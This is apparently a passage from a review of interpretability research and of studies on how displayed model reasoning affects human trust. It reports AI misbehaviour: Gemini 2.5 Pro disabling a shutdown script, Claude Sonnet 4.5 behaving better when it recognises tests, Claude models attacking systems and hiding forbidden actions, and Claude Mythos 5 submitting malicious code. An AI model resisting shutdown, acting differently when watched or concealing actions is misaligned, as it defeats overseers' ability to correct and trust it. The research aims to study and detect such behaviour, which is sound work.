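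Participants made their own prediction, saw the model's recommendation and then gave a final answer. In the later rounds, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the model 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

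Chen and colleagues conclude that the displayed reasoning displaced people's own knowledge, and the higher agreement in the later rounds supports this. The smaller gains are weaker evidence, because the reasoning also helped modestly in the early rounds, which left less room for improvement. Even completely faithful reasoning could have led people to give too little weight to what they knew.

#### Arguments for and against

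Including the case against an answer can make an explanation less persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with questions from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. They judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments, so they did not describe how R1 had reached its answers.

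The rates for accepting wrong answers below follow from the accuracy and the acceptance of right answers that the paper reports.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| R1's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
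| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the two-sided arguments and people who saw the full reasoning judged equally many answers correctly, and both groups accepted right answers about 21 points more often than wrong ones. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided arguments mainly made people accept fewer answers, which is better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

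The paper also reports that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But people who saw no explanation had the highest share, at 47 percent. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 47 and 53 percent in the table could easily be due to chance.

Asking people how much they trust a model is not enough to tell whether an explanation helped them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about scientific papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly, though a study this small could have missed a moderate effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studies how errors and a confident tone in a model's reasoning affect readers,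 also warns that the trust people report may differ from how they act.

A useful explanation should help people who write image prompts get the picture they want. *PromptCharm* (2024), by Zhijie Wang and colleagues, describes a tool that shows how much attention an image generator gives each word and lets users adjust it. In a controlled study with 12 people, participants made better pictures with the full tool than with versions that lacked the visualisation or the interactive controls. The study was small, and adjusting the attention edits the picture as well as helping to explain it, so it is unclear how much the explanation alone contributed.

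### Google DeepMind's case for practical tests

Since good proxy scores do not guarantee usefulness, some researchers want usefulness to decide which methods the field develops. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its goal of near-complete reverse engineering of networks. The team now looks for problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are practical tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal, usually one that concerns future models.

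Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations for this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. They doubt this happened but recommend checking for it.

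#### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The team based much of its argument on its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Reconstruction improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

Practical tests gave clearer answers. Researchers had expected a classifier built on a few readable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained on the full activations. But in their 2025 tests on detecting harmful requests, the probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds, and the SAE classifiers were clearly worse. SAEs also did poorly at making a model forget a subject, and they did not beat simpler steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that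 it was being tested.

Other groups got similar results. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage, even when data were scarce or labels wrong. In *AxBench* (2025), prompting a model steered it better than changing its activations, and SAEs were not competitive with the best methods. Part of this failure came from choosing the wrong features. When Arad and colleagues selected features by their effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better.

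Nanda and colleagues still think SAEs are good for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows about a particular person. When researchers already know what they want to find, they recommend collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. The team has therefore reduced its work on SAEs.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and found signs of confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to inspect its activations.

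### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research. One reason is that developers increasingly need to investigate misbehaviour. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team now helps to find the causes and explain them to the public. It had already helped to audit models before release. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

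Both teams now emphasise practical value, but only some practical tasks require a true explanation of the model. Someone who wants to block harmful requests can use any classifier that detects them reliably, even if no one understands how it works. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a company does need a true explanation.

### What task scores can miss

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that practical tests select the wrong research. Methods that inspect a model's internals require more resources than methods that only read its output, yet they have to outperform those methods on the same task. The tests therefore favor whichever research performs best, even if other research would have taught people more about the model. An SAE feature could describe a model correctly and still perform worse than a probe that uses information no feature captures.

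Undirected research may also be more valuable than short-term results suggest. One reply to the Google DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept this may be true and want some researchers to keep doing undirected research, but think too many already do. They suggest checking exploratory projects after about two weeks and looking for a task that confirms any insight. Lindsey's team, by their account, uses such tasks for a final check but finds them less helpful while exploring.

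Their definition of a task is broad enough to answer part of the objection. It includes predicting what an intervention will do, which tests understanding directly, and auditing exercises, which involve finding a goal planted in a model. But even auditing exercises can reward the wrong skill. In one exercise, the auditors could search the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some successes required little more than searching the text well.

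A method can also pass a test because of conditions that later change. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 90 of 100 lies in a test include an admission. The detector catches those 90, but if a later model admits only 10 lies in 100, it will catch only 10. The shutdown experiment depended on a similar condition, because the researchers could read the reason for Gemini's behaviour in its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought is the easiest method, but it may stop working as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

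Usefulness is hardest to apply as a standard when investigating misbehaviour, because a false explanation can seem useful for a long time. It can satisfy the public and give developers something to fix. If Anthropic had accepted that the word "vodka" caused Claude's Russian replies, it might have changed the wrong training data and learned of the mistake only when the replies continued. If the failure is rare, that could take months.

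The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) shows how investigators can test an explanation before acting on it. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. One possible explanation was that the model attacked only because it thought the target was part of a simulation. To test this, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, which counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, since the model may not have believed what it was told.
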